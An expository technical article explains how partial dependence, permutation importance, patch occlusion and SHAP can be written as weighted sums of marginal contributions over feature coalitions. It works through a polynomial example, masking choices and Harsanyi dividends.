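# How PDP, permutation importance, occlusion, SHAP, RISE and LIME weight coalitions of features

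## Setting up the calculation: coalitions, masking and marginal contributions

A feature attribution divides the credit for something a machine-learning model does among the model's inputs, or features, by giving each one a number. The features may be a patient's age, the pixels of a photograph or the words of a review. If a model puts one patient's risk of readmission at 30 per cent and the average is 12 per cent, an attribution might assign 10 of the extra 18 percentage points to age, 9 to kidney function and −1 to blood pressure. A local attribution like this one explains a single prediction, while a global one describes the model over a whole dataset.

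Many methods score features by switching them off, recording how the output changes, and averaging the changes. Joint partial dependence (joint PDP) fixes a group of features at chosen values and compares the average prediction with the overall average. Joint permutation feature importance shuffles a group of columns and measures how much the model's performance drops. Patch-Occlusion covers one patch of an image. SHAP averages a feature's effect over subsets of every size drawn from the other features, RISE covers an image with many random masks, and LIME fits a small linear model to the outputs for randomly masked inputs. All six can be written as a weighted sum of changes in output, though RISE only up to a constant and LIME only for some settings.

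A common formula is useful because the methods disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same feature order. Two explanations can differ without either being mistaken. For methods that switch features off, the differences come from how they define "off", which output they measure, and how much weight they give each recorded change.

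### Switching a feature off

To measure how much age contributed to a prediction, we need to compare it with a prediction made without age. Most models cannot make that second prediction because they require a value for every input. Leaving age blank either causes an error or triggers a default that nobody chose deliberately. The user therefore has to supply a rule that turns the model F into a function of any subset of its features.

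D is the set of all d features. A coalition T is a set of features left switched on while the others are off, and F(x; T) is the model's output at the point x when only the features in T are known. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, require that F(x; T) equal F(x) when every feature is on, and that it not depend on the values of the features that are off. Blurring part of an image can easily break the second requirement, because large shapes such as mountains stay visible and the output still depends on the pixels that the blur was meant to remove. Retraining a separate model for every coalition satisfies both requirements, but 20 features would need about a million models, and the result would describe all of them rather than the one in use.

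Most methods therefore keep the model and fill in the absent features, which is called masking. Three ways of masking cover nearly everything that follows. The model F = x₁ + x₂, explained at the point (4, 4), shows how they differ. In the data, both features have mean 2 and variance 1, and they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.5. Suppose feature 1 is on and feature 2 is off.

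Baseline masking puts a fixed value b in each empty place:

F(x; T) = F(x on T, b elsewhere).

Common baselines include zeros, the mean of each feature and a grey patch. With b = 0, the output here is 4 + 0 = 4.

Marginal masking draws the absent features from the data at large, without regard to the features that are on, and averages:

F(x; T) = E[F(x on T, X elsewhere)].

In practice, one takes a set of background rows, sets the known features to their known values in every row, runs the model on each row and averages the outputs. Feature 2 averages 2, so the average output is 4 + 2 = 6. Authors who use causal terms call this version interventional because it sets the known features directly. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) still builds its value function this way.

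Conditional masking also averages, but only over values that go together with the known ones:

F(x; T) = E[F(X) | X = x on T].

Since the features correlate, a high x₁ makes a high x₂ more likely. The expected value of x₂ given x₁ = 4 is 2 + 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 3, and the output is 7.

| Masking | Both off | Feature 1 on | Both on | Change from adding feature 1 to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, b = 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
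| Marginal | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Conditional | 4 | 7 | 8 | 3 |

The model and the point are the same in each row, and feature 1 gets 4, 2 or 3.

The choice of masking sometimes makes no difference. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that conditional and marginal masking agree when the features are independent, and that marginal masking agrees with a baseline at the mean when the model is linear. In the table, for example, a baseline of 2 would have given 6. According to Enouen and Liu (2025) in *INSTASHAP*, the original SHAP paper introduced marginal and baseline masking on these grounds, as simplifications of the conditional version.

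Without the linearity condition, a baseline at the mean and marginal masking can give different values. If the model is x₁ × x₂ and both features are off, a baseline at the mean gives 2 × 2 = 4, while marginal masking gives the mean of the product, which is 4.5, because the two absent features still correlate with each other. When features are correlated, marginal masking can feed the model combinations of values that never occur in the data, and conditional masking credits a feature with part of what its correlates do.

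### Which output to record

A value function v assigns one number to each coalition. Masking gives F(x; T), but the user must still choose how to turn it into that number. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three options.

- The prediction at one point: v(T) = F(x; T). This gives local attributions.
- The negative risk: v(T) = −E[loss(F(X; T), Y)], where Y is the true outcome and the average runs over the data. The minus sign makes v rise when a coalition helps the model predict.
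- The variance of the prediction: v(T) = Var[F(X; T)], which measures how much the output moves when only the features in T vary. It needs no true outcomes.

Negative risk and variance both give global attributions, but the attributions can differ. A feature that a model has overfitted to may change the predictions substantially without making them more accurate.

Much of the vocabulary comes from cooperative game theory, where v is called a game and the features are its players. In an example from Covert and colleagues, v(T) is the profit that a group T of a firm's employees makes by working together, and the question is how much to pay each employee.

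### A running example

Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate their framework with a polynomial that is small enough to work by hand and still has interactions in it:

F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

We add a fourth feature, x₄, which does not affect F, explain the prediction at (1, 1, 1, 1), and mask with a baseline of 0. Each coalition's value is then the number of terms that stay nonzero when the absent features are set to 0. For example, when only features 1 and 3 are present, the terms x₁ and x₃ each equal 1 and the two products equal 0, so v({1, 3}) = 2.

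| Coalition T | v(T) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| {1} | 1 |
| {2} | 1 |
| {3} | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 3 |
| {1, 3} | 2 |
| {2, 3} | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 5 |

Four features make 16 coalitions. The other eight are these with feature 4 added, and they have the same values.

The table holds under other set-ups too. If the features are independent with mean 0, marginal and conditional masking reproduce it. If they are also standard normal, the variance output reproduces it as well, because each of the five terms has variance 1 and no two of them correlate. The negative risk under squared loss, with F(X) as the true outcome, gives the same column minus 5, from −5 with no features on to 0 with all of them on. The variance and risk columns match the predictions in this way partly because of the chosen point. At (2, 1, 1, 1), the prediction for {1, 2} would be 5 instead of 3, but the variance would not change.

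### Marginal contributions and the general formula

The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition T that lacks it is the change from adding it:

v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T).

In the example, the marginal contribution of feature 1 is 1 when no other feature is on, 2 when only feature 2 is on, 1 when only feature 3 is on, and 3 when both are on. Nothing in the model makes one of these values *the* effect of feature 1.

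A feature's marginal contribution can change in sign as well as size. Fumagalli and colleagues gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" to a language model that scores film reviews. The word "but" lowered the score on its own and raised it when added to the rest of the sentence, presumably because it shifts the emphasis away from "bad". Anyone who wants one number for the effect of "but" has to decide how much weight to give each case.

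The same definition works for a group of features. If a coalition T contains no features from a set S, the joint marginal contribution of S to T is v(T ∪ S) − v(T), the change from adding all of S at once. In the example, the joint marginal contribution of S = {1, 2} is 3 when no other feature is on and 5 − 1 = 4 when feature 3 is on.

An attribution then takes a weighted sum over all the coalitions that S could join:

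φ(S) = Σ w(T) · [v(T ∪ S) − v(T)], summed over all T ⊆ D∖S,

where the weights w(T) add up to 1. For a single feature, S = {i}. If no weight is negative, there is a simple way to read the formula: draw a coalition T at random with probability w(T), add S, note the change, and repeat. φ(S) is the long-run average. Game theorists studied such averages well before anyone applied them to models, under the names "probabilistic values" for single players and "generalised values" for groups. Generalised values carry the extra condition that w(T) depends only on the sizes of S and T. Nothing in the sum itself requires that, and a method can put its whole weight on one coalition.

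Some properties hold for any choice of weights. A null feature, one whose marginal contribution is zero at every coalition, gets zero, so feature 4 never gets credit. If the contribution of S is the same at every coalition, φ(S) equals that amount, because the weights add up to 1. The weighting therefore matters only where features interact. Under baseline masking, every method of this form gives the same answer for a model that is a sum of one-feature terms. In the running example, the possible values of φ for feature 1 under non-negative weights range from 1 to 3.

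The formula uses only differences between values of v, so adding a constant to every value doesn't change the result. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, follow game theory in requiring that the empty coalition have value 0. A model usually still predicts a nonzero value when every feature is masked, but subtracting that prediction from every value of v satisfies the requirement.

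Defining a method of this kind requires both a value function and a weighting. Two methods with identical weights can disagree because they mask differently, as in the two-feature table above, where feature 1 got three different scores even though all the weight was on the empty coalition. Covert and colleagues list many similar cases among published methods. Occlusion and Prediction Difference Analysis both remove one feature (or patch) from the complete input and record the change in the prediction, but Occlusion replaces it with zeros, while Prediction Difference Analysis uses the conditional distribution. SHAP and its global relative SAGE use the same weights and, in their theoretical form, the same masking, but SHAP explains a single prediction and SAGE explains the loss over a dataset.

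The value function probably deserves more attention than it gets. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) argue in *Beyond Shapley Values* that no way of sharing out the values can repair a badly chosen value function, and that the axioms cited in favour of a method usually concern the sharing alone. They also point out that different value functions can give the same total. For example, all three rows of the two-feature table reach 8 with both features on. An attribution that adds up correctly may therefore still rest on a masking that does not suit the question.

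### Groups of features

Masking one of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a small photograph barely changes a model's output, and few people would care about a single pixel's effect. Users therefore group features into square patches of an image, superpixels (connected regions of similar colour), or related table columns, such as latitude and longitude or the several yes/no columns that encode one categorical variable. For graph models, a node is a natural unit, and *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) masks whole nodes by replacing all of a node's features with a baseline.

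For a unit like this, we need the joint effect of its members, which generally differs from the sum of their individual effects. Take a model that returns the larger of two inputs, explained at (1, 1) with baseline 0. Switching off either input alone leaves the output at 1, so the individual effects are both 0. Switching off both lowers the output to 0, so the joint effect is 1. Neighbouring pixels are often redundant in this way, which is why removing pixels one at a time can make a clearly visible object look irrelevant. The sum can also be too small when features are added to the empty coalition. In the running example, features 1 and 2 contribute 1 each when added alone and 3 when added together.

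There are two ways to set up the calculation for groups. The first treats each group, such as a patch, as a single player, so D becomes a list of patches that are each wholly on or wholly off. The second leaves D unchanged and computes φ(S) for the group of interest, so the coalitions T may contain parts of other groups. The two methods give the same result when all the weight is on the empty coalition or on the coalition of everything outside S, but they generally differ when the weight is spread over many coalitions.

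### Harsanyi dividends

Since interactions are what make the weights matter, it helps to have the interactions of v written out separately. The Harsanyi dividend m(L) is the part of v that the features in L produce together and that no smaller subset of them produces. Il Idrissi and colleagues give the recursive definition: start with m(none) = v(none), then for each larger set subtract what its subsets already account for,

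m(L) = v(L) − Σ m(K), summed over all K smaller than and contained in L.

Unrolling the recursion gives an alternating sum, m(L) = Σ (−1)^(|L|−|K|) v(K) over all K ⊆ L. The value of a coalition is the sum of the dividends of its subsets: v(T) = Σ m(L) over all L ⊆ T. The dividends contain the same information as v, sorted by which features have to be present.

For the running example the steps are short. Each of features 1, 2 and 3 has dividend 1. The pair {1, 2} has 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3} have 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so features 1 and 3 do not interact by themselves. The triple has

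m({1, 2, 3}) = 5 − (1 + 1 + 1) − (1 + 0 + 0) = 1,

and every set that includes feature 4 has 0. The five non-zero dividends match the five terms of the polynomial, one for one.

That match depends on the baseline. Take F = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With baseline 0, the dividends of {1}, {2} and {1, 2} are again 1 each. With baseline (−1, −1), v is −1 for the empty coalition, −1 for either feature alone and 3 for both, so each single feature has a dividend of 0 and the pair has 4. The model and its prediction are the same, but the two features no longer have separate effects, only an interaction. Whether two features interact therefore always depends on the masking.

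Dividends can also be negative, which indicates redundancy. In the model that returns the larger of two inputs, each input has dividend 1 and the pair has −1. Fumagalli and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of Californian house prices, using the variance output. Latitude and longitude each had a large dividend alone and a negative one together, as might be expected, since they partly encode the same neighbourhoods.

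The dividends make it possible to see what a weighting does before computing anything else. Adding S to T brings in exactly those dividends m(L) for which L overlaps S and the rest of L is already in T. Putting this into the general formula gives

φ(S) = Σ m(L) · W(L∖S), summed over all L that overlap S,

where W(K) is the total weight of the coalitions that contain K. A dividend that lies wholly inside S always counts in full, since every coalition contains the empty set. A dividend that S shares with outside features counts only as often as the weighting has those features switched on.

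For feature 1 in the running example, φ({1}) = 1 + W({2}) + W({2, 3}). Feature 3 interacts only through the triple, so φ({3}) = 1 + W({1, 2}). For the pair {1, 2} taken jointly, three of the dividends lie inside the group and the weighting affects only the triple's dividend, so φ({1, 2}) = 3 + W({3}). This is 3 if feature 3 is never on, 4 if it is always on, and 3.5 if it is on half the time.

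## Using a single coalition: joint PDP, joint permutation importance and Patch-Occlusion

The simplest weighting puts the whole weight of 1 on one coalition, which reduces the general formula to a single difference. Published methods use one of two coalitions for this. Joint PDP adds the group S when no other feature is on:

φ(S) = v(S) − v(none).

Fumagalli and colleagues call this the pure effect. Patch-Occlusion and joint permutation importance add S when every other feature is already on, which gives the full effect:

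φ(S) = v(D) − v(D∖S).

| Method | Coalition T | Masking | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint PDP | none | marginal | prediction at one point |
| Patch-Occlusion | all features outside S | baseline | prediction at one point |
| Joint permutation importance | all features outside S | marginal | negative loss over a dataset |

The pure effect includes only the dividends of coalitions wholly inside S, while the full effect includes the dividends of all coalitions that overlap S. Computing either effect requires only two values of v, however many features the model has.

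### Partial dependence

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one or two features. To draw one for age, we set age to 30 in every row of the dataset and average the predictions. We repeat this for 31, 32 and so on, then plot the averages. With two features, the plot is a surface whose height at x is v(S), the value of the coalition S of plotted features under marginal masking.

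The height of a PDP is an average prediction, whereas an attribution measures a change in prediction, so turning a height into an attribution requires subtracting the mean prediction, v(none). In the hospital model from the previous section, the mean prediction is a 12 per cent risk of readmission, and the plot for a feature that the model ignores is a flat line at 12 per cent. Reading this height as an attribution would credit the feature with 12 percentage points, but subtracting the mean gives the correct answer of 0. In the two-feature table of the previous section, the subtraction turns a height of 6 into feature 1's marginal score of 2. It shifts the whole curve by the same amount, so it isn't needed if only the curve's shape matters.

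A group's pure effect includes the interactions among its members. If the features in the running example are independent and standard normal, the surface for features 1 and 2 is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. The term x₁x₂x₃ drops out because x₃ averages to zero. At (1, 1) the surface equals 3, and the mean prediction is 0, so the pair's pure effect is 3, including its dividend.

That averaging can hide differences between rows. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot instead draws one line per row of data. In the running example, the line for feature 1 has slope 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which is 3 for a row with x₂ = x₃ = 1 and −1 for a row with x₂ = −1 and x₃ = 1. The partial dependence curve has slope 1 and doesn't show that the slope is negative for some rows. Fumagalli and colleagues classify an ICE line, measured from the row's own prediction, as a full effect, because everything else about the row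 stays in place. The same model runs show what changing the feature does to each row and, when averaged over the data, give the pure effect at one point.

### Covering a patch of an image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier had located the object or was relying on its surroundings. They covered part of the image with a grey square, moved the square around and watched the classifier's output. The square moves by a fixed step from left to right and top to bottom, and, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes, the changes in the output form a heat map. At each position S is the set of covered pixels, and the score is

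φ(S) = F(x) − F(x outside S, grey on S).

A positive score means that covering the patch lowers the output for the class, so the patch supported it.

Patch-Occlusion needs one model run per patch position, plus one for the uncovered image. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 16-pixel square patch moved 16 pixels at a time has 14 × 14 = 196 positions. Moving it 8 pixels at a time gives a finer map but requires 27 × 27 = 729 positions. Most pixels then lie in four different patches, and a common way to colour a pixel is to average the scores of the patches that contain it. Each score measures the effect of covering a whole patch, so even the finer map doesn't isolate the effect of a single pixel.

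Patch size affects the scores as well as the sharpness of the map. Suppose a classifier needs at least one of a dog's ears to be visible. A square that covers one ear leaves the output unchanged and scores 0, while a square large enough to cover both scores the full drop. The large square detects evidence that the small one misses, but it gives the same score to everything between the ears. At the extreme, a square as large as the image scores v(D) − v(none) and gives no information about location. Comparing two or three sizes is a quick check, and a region that scores zero under a small square but high under a large one probably contains redundant evidence.

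The fill colour is the baseline, so it matters for the same reasons as any baseline. Suppose a toy model adds up pixel brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and we occlude a patch of 100 mid-grey pixels at 0.5. The patch scores 0 if we fill it with the same grey, 50 with black and −50 with white. Image classifiers are more complicated, but a grey square over a grey road or an elephant still removes very little. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) mentions black superpixels as an alternative to the grey square, and Zhou and colleagues used random pixel values.

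A fill can also add features of its own, such as the sharp edges and flat texture of a uniform square, and a classifier may react to them. In one occlusion map from *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, which shows the most likely class at each position of the patch, the network confuses an Afghan hound with an ice lolly. We can't tell from such a map alone whether the missing part of the dog or the inserted patch caused the error. Prediction Difference Analysis, or PredDiff, avoids an artificial patch by using conditional masking, and *PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021) identifies the method's score with a single term of the Shapley sum.

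### Shuffling a group of columns

Permutation feature importance (PFI) came from work on random forests and occlusion from work on image networks, and the two look unrelated. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Removal-based explanations*, set them side by side and point out that both remove one feature from the complete input and record the change. Permutation importance removes it by randomising instead of by a fixed value, and records the model's performance over a dataset instead of one prediction. The joint version does this for a group S:

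1. Run the model on a dataset with known outcomes, preferably one it was not trained on, and record the average loss.
2. Draw one random order of the rows.
3. Rearrange all the columns in S by that order, so that each row receives the values of S from another row as a block. Leave the other columns as they are.
4. Run the same model again, without retraining, and record the average loss.
5. Subtract the loss in step 1 from the loss in step 4. Repeat with new random orders and average the differences.

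All columns in S must use the same permutation. If latitude and longitude were shuffled separately, some Californian houses would be placed in the Pacific, and the score would partly reflect the model's predictions for those locations. With a shared permutation, each pair of coordinates still belongs to a real house, although it no longer matches the other columns.

The number of repeats needed in step 5 depends on the size of the dataset. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest uses to find features it can delete from its recommendation models. For the same number of model evaluations, shuffling 150,000 rows once ranked the features better than shuffling 15,000 rows ten times. The single shuffle's rank correlation with a reference run on 1.5 million rows was higher by 0.11 to 0.28.

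*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) covers permutation as well as Shapley-based scores and refitting, which trains a new model without the group. Refitting measures how well a new model can perform without S, while permutation measures how much the existing model relies on S. These can differ. If another column carries the same information as S, the new model can learn to use that column and perform just as well, even though the old model relied heavily on S.

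### Average loss and loss of the average

The five steps don't quite compute the full effect of the negative risk as the previous section defined it. That value function averages the prediction over the absent features and then takes the loss of the average, whereas shuffling takes the loss of each prediction and then averages the losses. Fumagalli and colleagues write PFI in the first form, while *LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) defines it in the second, which matches the software.

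A very small case shows the difference. Let y = F(x) = x₁, where x₁ has mean 0 and variance 1, and use squared loss. The model is perfect, so its loss on the intact data is 0. After shuffling, a row with value x₁ gets the value x₁′ of another row, and the average loss is

E[(x₁′ − x₁)²] = 1 + 1 = 2.

Under the risk value function, the model without feature 1 predicts the average of x₁′, which is 0, and the loss is

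E[(0 − x₁)²] = 1.

PFI reports 2, and the full effect of the negative risk is 1.

The general gap for squared loss follows from splitting the error of a random prediction. Fix a row (x, y) and let Z be the prediction when the values of S come from a random other row. Then

E[(Z − y)²] = (E[Z] − y)² + Var(Z).

The first part is the loss of the averaged prediction. Averaging over all the rows gives

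PFI(S) = [v(D) − v(D∖S)] + E[Var(Z)],

so PFI exceeds the full effect by the variance of the prediction over the permuted values, averaged over the rows. The gap is never negative, and by Jensen's inequality the same is true for every convex loss. Wang and colleagues use this split for single rows, with the model's original prediction in place of y, and call the parts displacement and dispersion. When the replacement values come from the conditional distribution, the two are equal on average, and the importance is exactly twice the loss of the averaged prediction.

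Ordinary shuffling also doubles the score if the features are independent and the model is perfect, so the ranking of the features stays the same. Outside those conditions, the ranking may change. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are identical copies of a standard normal variable and y = F(x) = x₁x₂, shuffling x₁ gives a PFI of 4, while the risk version gives 3. The two scores also differ if the model's prediction is x₁ but the outcome has mean 0 and is independent of x₁, as might happen with severe overfitting. PFI is then 0 because the shuffled column is as useless as the original. The risk version is −1 because replacing x₁ with its average would improve the predictions. A user looking for features that harm the model would therefore find x₁ with the risk version but miss it with PFI.

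None of this affects the weighting. If we define v(T) as minus the average loss over the random fillings, PFI equals v(D) − v(D∖S) exactly, with all the weight on D∖S. Only the value function must change, which matters when comparing PFI with SAGE, because SAGE uses the loss of the averaged prediction. In the running example with independent standard normal features and F(X) as the outcome, the full effects of the four features are 3, 3, 2 and 0 under the risk value function, while their PFI values are 6, 6, 4 and 0.

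### What a single coalition misses

Two models, each with two features, show where each effect fails. The OR model outputs 1 if at least one feature is 1, and the AND model outputs 1 only if both are. We explain the prediction at (1, 1) with a baseline of 0.

| Model | v(none) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Pure effect of each feature | Full effect of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
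| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On inputs of 0 and 1, the OR model is the same as the earlier model that returns the larger of two inputs. Occlusion gives both features zero, even though the prediction depends only on them. In the AND model, adding one feature to an empty input changes nothing because the other is still missing, so partial dependence gives both features zero. A score of zero from either method therefore does not show that the model ignores the feature. SHAP averages over the two coalitions and gives each feature one half in both models.

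Fumagalli and colleagues found a case similar to AND in their model of Californian house prices. When the value function is the variance of the prediction, median income has almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude. An analyst who looked only at pure effects might have dropped one of the model's main inputs.

Taking the two features as a group removes the problem here. The joint effect of the pair is 1 in both models, since no feature remains outside the group. In a larger model, joint effects can still depend on the coalition, as the last row for the running example shows:

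| Features | Pure effect | Full effect |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 3 |
| {2} | 1 | 3 |
| {3} | 1 | 2 |
| {4} | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} jointly | 3 | 4 |

The prediction is 5 above the baseline. The four pure effects add up to 3, because they leave out the dividends of {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}. The four full effects add up to 8, because they count the pair's dividend twice and the triple's three times. Neither set adds up to 5, so showing the effects as percentages of a total would be misleading.

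### Group scores on real models

Redundancy is common because people build features from other features. Sadeghi and Karami (2026), in *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS-WISE photometric classification*, trained random forests to tell galaxies, quasars and stars apart in a catalogue of 3.65 million objects. Three of their inputs measure an object's apparent size and are functions of the same measured radius. Shuffling these inputs one at a time gave importances of 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0005, which add up to 0.0007, whereas shuffling them together gave 0.0021.

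A joint score can exceed the sum of the individual scores even if the model doesn't multiply features. Suppose a model averages three identical copies of a standard normal feature and predicts the outcome perfectly. Shuffling one copy changes the prediction by a third of the difference between two random values of the feature, so under squared loss each copy scores 2/9 and the three scores add up to 2/3. Shuffling all three copies together gives a score of 2. This is three times the sum, as in the astronomical data, but the match is probably a coincidence because Sadeghi and Karami's score is based on classification performance, not squared error.

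Even the joint score depends heavily on which other features stay on. Redshift separates the classes so well that it has an importance of 0.5312, or 80 per cent of the total, and size hardly matters when redshift is in the model. Without redshift, the joint importance of the three size features is 0.1422, about 68 times its value with redshift. Surface brightness, whose formula also uses the radius, was not shuffled with the size features. The model could still recover some information about size from it, so 0.1422 may well be too low. Sadeghi and Karami warn that the figure measures how much the model relies on size and should not be credited to the two engineered features, since adding engineered size features to the raw measurements did not improve the classifier.

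Some definitions of group importance rule out a joint score above the sum of the members' scores. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features* (2025) studies models that are sums of one-feature curves. It measures a group's importance by adding up its members' contributions for each row, then averaging the absolute values of those totals. By the triangle inequality, the group's score can't exceed the sum of its members' scores, and it is lower when their contributions tend to cancel. For the three copies above, the group's score equals the sum. Anyone reporting that a group is "more important than its parts" therefore needs to state which measure they used.

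At Pinterest, the sum of the single scores was misleading in the other direction. Arun and colleagues report the percentage change in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, so a positive number means that shuffling improved the model. They tested 189 feature groups that had each looked harmless to remove, using 1.5 million examples. The single changes added up to +6.554 per cent, but shuffling all 189 groups together gave only +3.084 per cent. When they shuffled the groups cumulatively, from least to most important, the gain peaked at 3.899 per cent after 64 groups and then declined, so some of the later groups carried useful information once their substitutes had been shuffled. For another of the model's outputs, which predicts clicks through to a website, the single changes added up to −10.698 per cent but the joint change was +1.996 per cent, so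 the sum had the wrong sign for deciding whether to remove the whole set.

The joint score is the right offline measure for deleting a set of features, but Pinterest doesn't treat it as sufficient. For a search model with 111 features, the team proposed removing 32, 48 or 59. All three sets passed the joint test and then a test with retrained models. In a live experiment, removing 59 features made one monitored metric worse, and Pinterest launched the version with 48 removed.

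A joint score can also show that each of several overlapping groups matters without showing which one matters most. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) reports a simulation with 14 groups, of which three contained all the predictive features and shared many of them. A leave-out method picked out the right three but gave them identical scores because they overlapped. Similarly, in the running example, the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} all have a full effect of 4, although their pure effects are 3, 2 and 2.

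### Computing both effects for one prediction

The pure and full effects fail in opposite situations, so computing both and looking at their difference makes sense. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) does this for tabular models. For each feature i and each of about 100 background rows, the method runs the model on four inputs: the instance itself, the instance with feature i taken from the background row, the background row with feature i taken from the instance, and the background row itself. Averaging the outputs over the rows gives v(D), v(D∖{i}), v({i}) and v(none) under marginal masking. The standalone effect is the pure effect, which equals the centred partial dependence, and the in-context effect is the full effect. Their difference is the sum of the dividends that feature i shares with other features.

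Oh then labels each feature by comparing its standalone effect with its in-context effect. Context can amplify, reverse or weaken an effect, and one more number is needed to tell why an effect weakened. Take two features that are uniform between 0 and 1 and count as "high" above 0.5. In an OR model with both features high, feature 1 has a standalone effect of 0.25 and an in-context effect of 0, because feature 2 makes it redundant. In an AND model with feature 1 high and feature 2 low, feature 1 has the same two effects, but here the low value of feature 2 prevents it from changing the output. The two cases differ in the effect of the remaining features without feature 1, v(D∖{1}) − v(none), which is +0.25 in the OR case and −0.25 in the AND case. Computing this number takes no extra model runs.

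In tests on fitted random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, the labels were right in 74 per cent of redundant cases and 76 per cent of switched-off cases. Labels based only on the sign and size of Shapley interaction values were wrong in all of these cases. The extra number seems to explain the difference, since the Shapley-based labels became about as accurate as Oh's once they used an equivalent quantity. Oh's method was somewhat worse than specialised indices at finding which pairs interact, and 1.4 to 15 times slower than a standard sampling version of SHAP.

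A model of medical insurance charges shows why the comparison has to be made person by person. Averaged over 50 test cases and ignoring signs, smoking had a standalone effect of $7,776 and an in-context effect of $8,207. These similar averages hide how much the effect of smoking depended on the other features, which raised it by $7,198 on average for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more and lowered it by $8,804 for smokers below 30.

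Cancellation can also happen within a single prediction. In the model x₁ + x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of 0, feature 1 has a pure effect of 1 and a full effect of 1. The difference is zero, so feature 1 appears not to interact with the others. Yet it contributes 2 when feature 2 is the only other feature on, and 0 when feature 3 is. Only a method that gives some weight to these intermediate coalitions can detect either contribution.

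## Averaging over all coalition sizes: SHAP

SHAP gives weight to every coalition, including the intermediate ones that the pure and full effects skip. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced it for explaining single predictions. A feature's SHAP value is its Shapley value, after a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among players:

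φ(i) = Σ t!(d−t−1)!/d! · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)], summed over all T ⊆ D∖{i},

where t is the number of features in T. Fumagalli and colleagues call this the partial effect.

### Adding features in random order

The factorials come from counting the orders in which the d features can be added one at a time. Feature i's Shapley value is the average, over all d! orders, of the change in v when feature i is added.

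The weight of a coalition T is then the share of orders in which exactly the members of T arrive before feature i. The t members of T can arrive in t! different orders. Feature i comes next, and the other d − t − 1 features can follow in (d − t − 1)! orders. Dividing the product of these two counts by d! gives the weight in the formula.

In the running example, feature 4 adds 0 at any position in an order, so we can leave it out and list the six orders of the other three features.

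| Order of arrival | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 11/6 | 11/6 | 4/3 |

Every row adds up to 5 because the arrivals take v from v(none) to v(D) step by step, so the averages also add up to 5: 11/6 + 11/6 + 4/3 + 0 = 5. The pure effects of the same features added up to 3, and the full effects to 8.

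### The weight of each coalition size

A feature is as likely to arrive first as last or anywhere in between. The number of features already present is therefore equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to d − 1, and each coalition size has a total weight of 1/d. Coalitions of the same size share that weight equally, so we can also write

w(T) = 1/d ÷ (number of coalitions of size t), where that number is C(d−1, t).

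For feature 1 in the running example, with feature 4 back in, the weights are:

| Size t | Coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight | Average contribution of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 4/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3 |

The plain average of the last column is 11/6 again.

As the number of features grows, the weights of individual coalitions become very unequal. With 20 features, feature i could join the empty coalition or any of 92,378 coalitions of nine features. Each of these two sizes has a total weight of 1/20, so the empty coalition counts 92,378 times as much as any one coalition of nine. The pure and full effects each have a weight of 1/d. Together they have all the weight when there are two features and a tenth of it when there are 20.

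Enouen and Liu give an equivalent method that uses the same coalitions for every feature. They draw a size between 0 and d, with all sizes equally likely, and then a coalition of that size from all d features. The Shapley value of feature i is the average, over these coalitions, of v with i switched on minus v with i switched off. Exact computation requires v at all 2^d coalitions, about a million for 20 features, so most software uses sampling or KernelSHAP, a weighted regression with the same solution.

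### How SHAP divides an interaction

The dividend m(L) enters the total when the last member of L arrives. Each member is equally likely to be last, so on average each gets an equal share:

φ(i) = Σ m(L)/|L|, summed over all L that contain i.

Feature 1 in the running example gets 1 for its own term, 1/2 for the pair and 1/3 for the triple, for a total of 11/6. Feature 3 gets 1 + 1/3 = 4/3.

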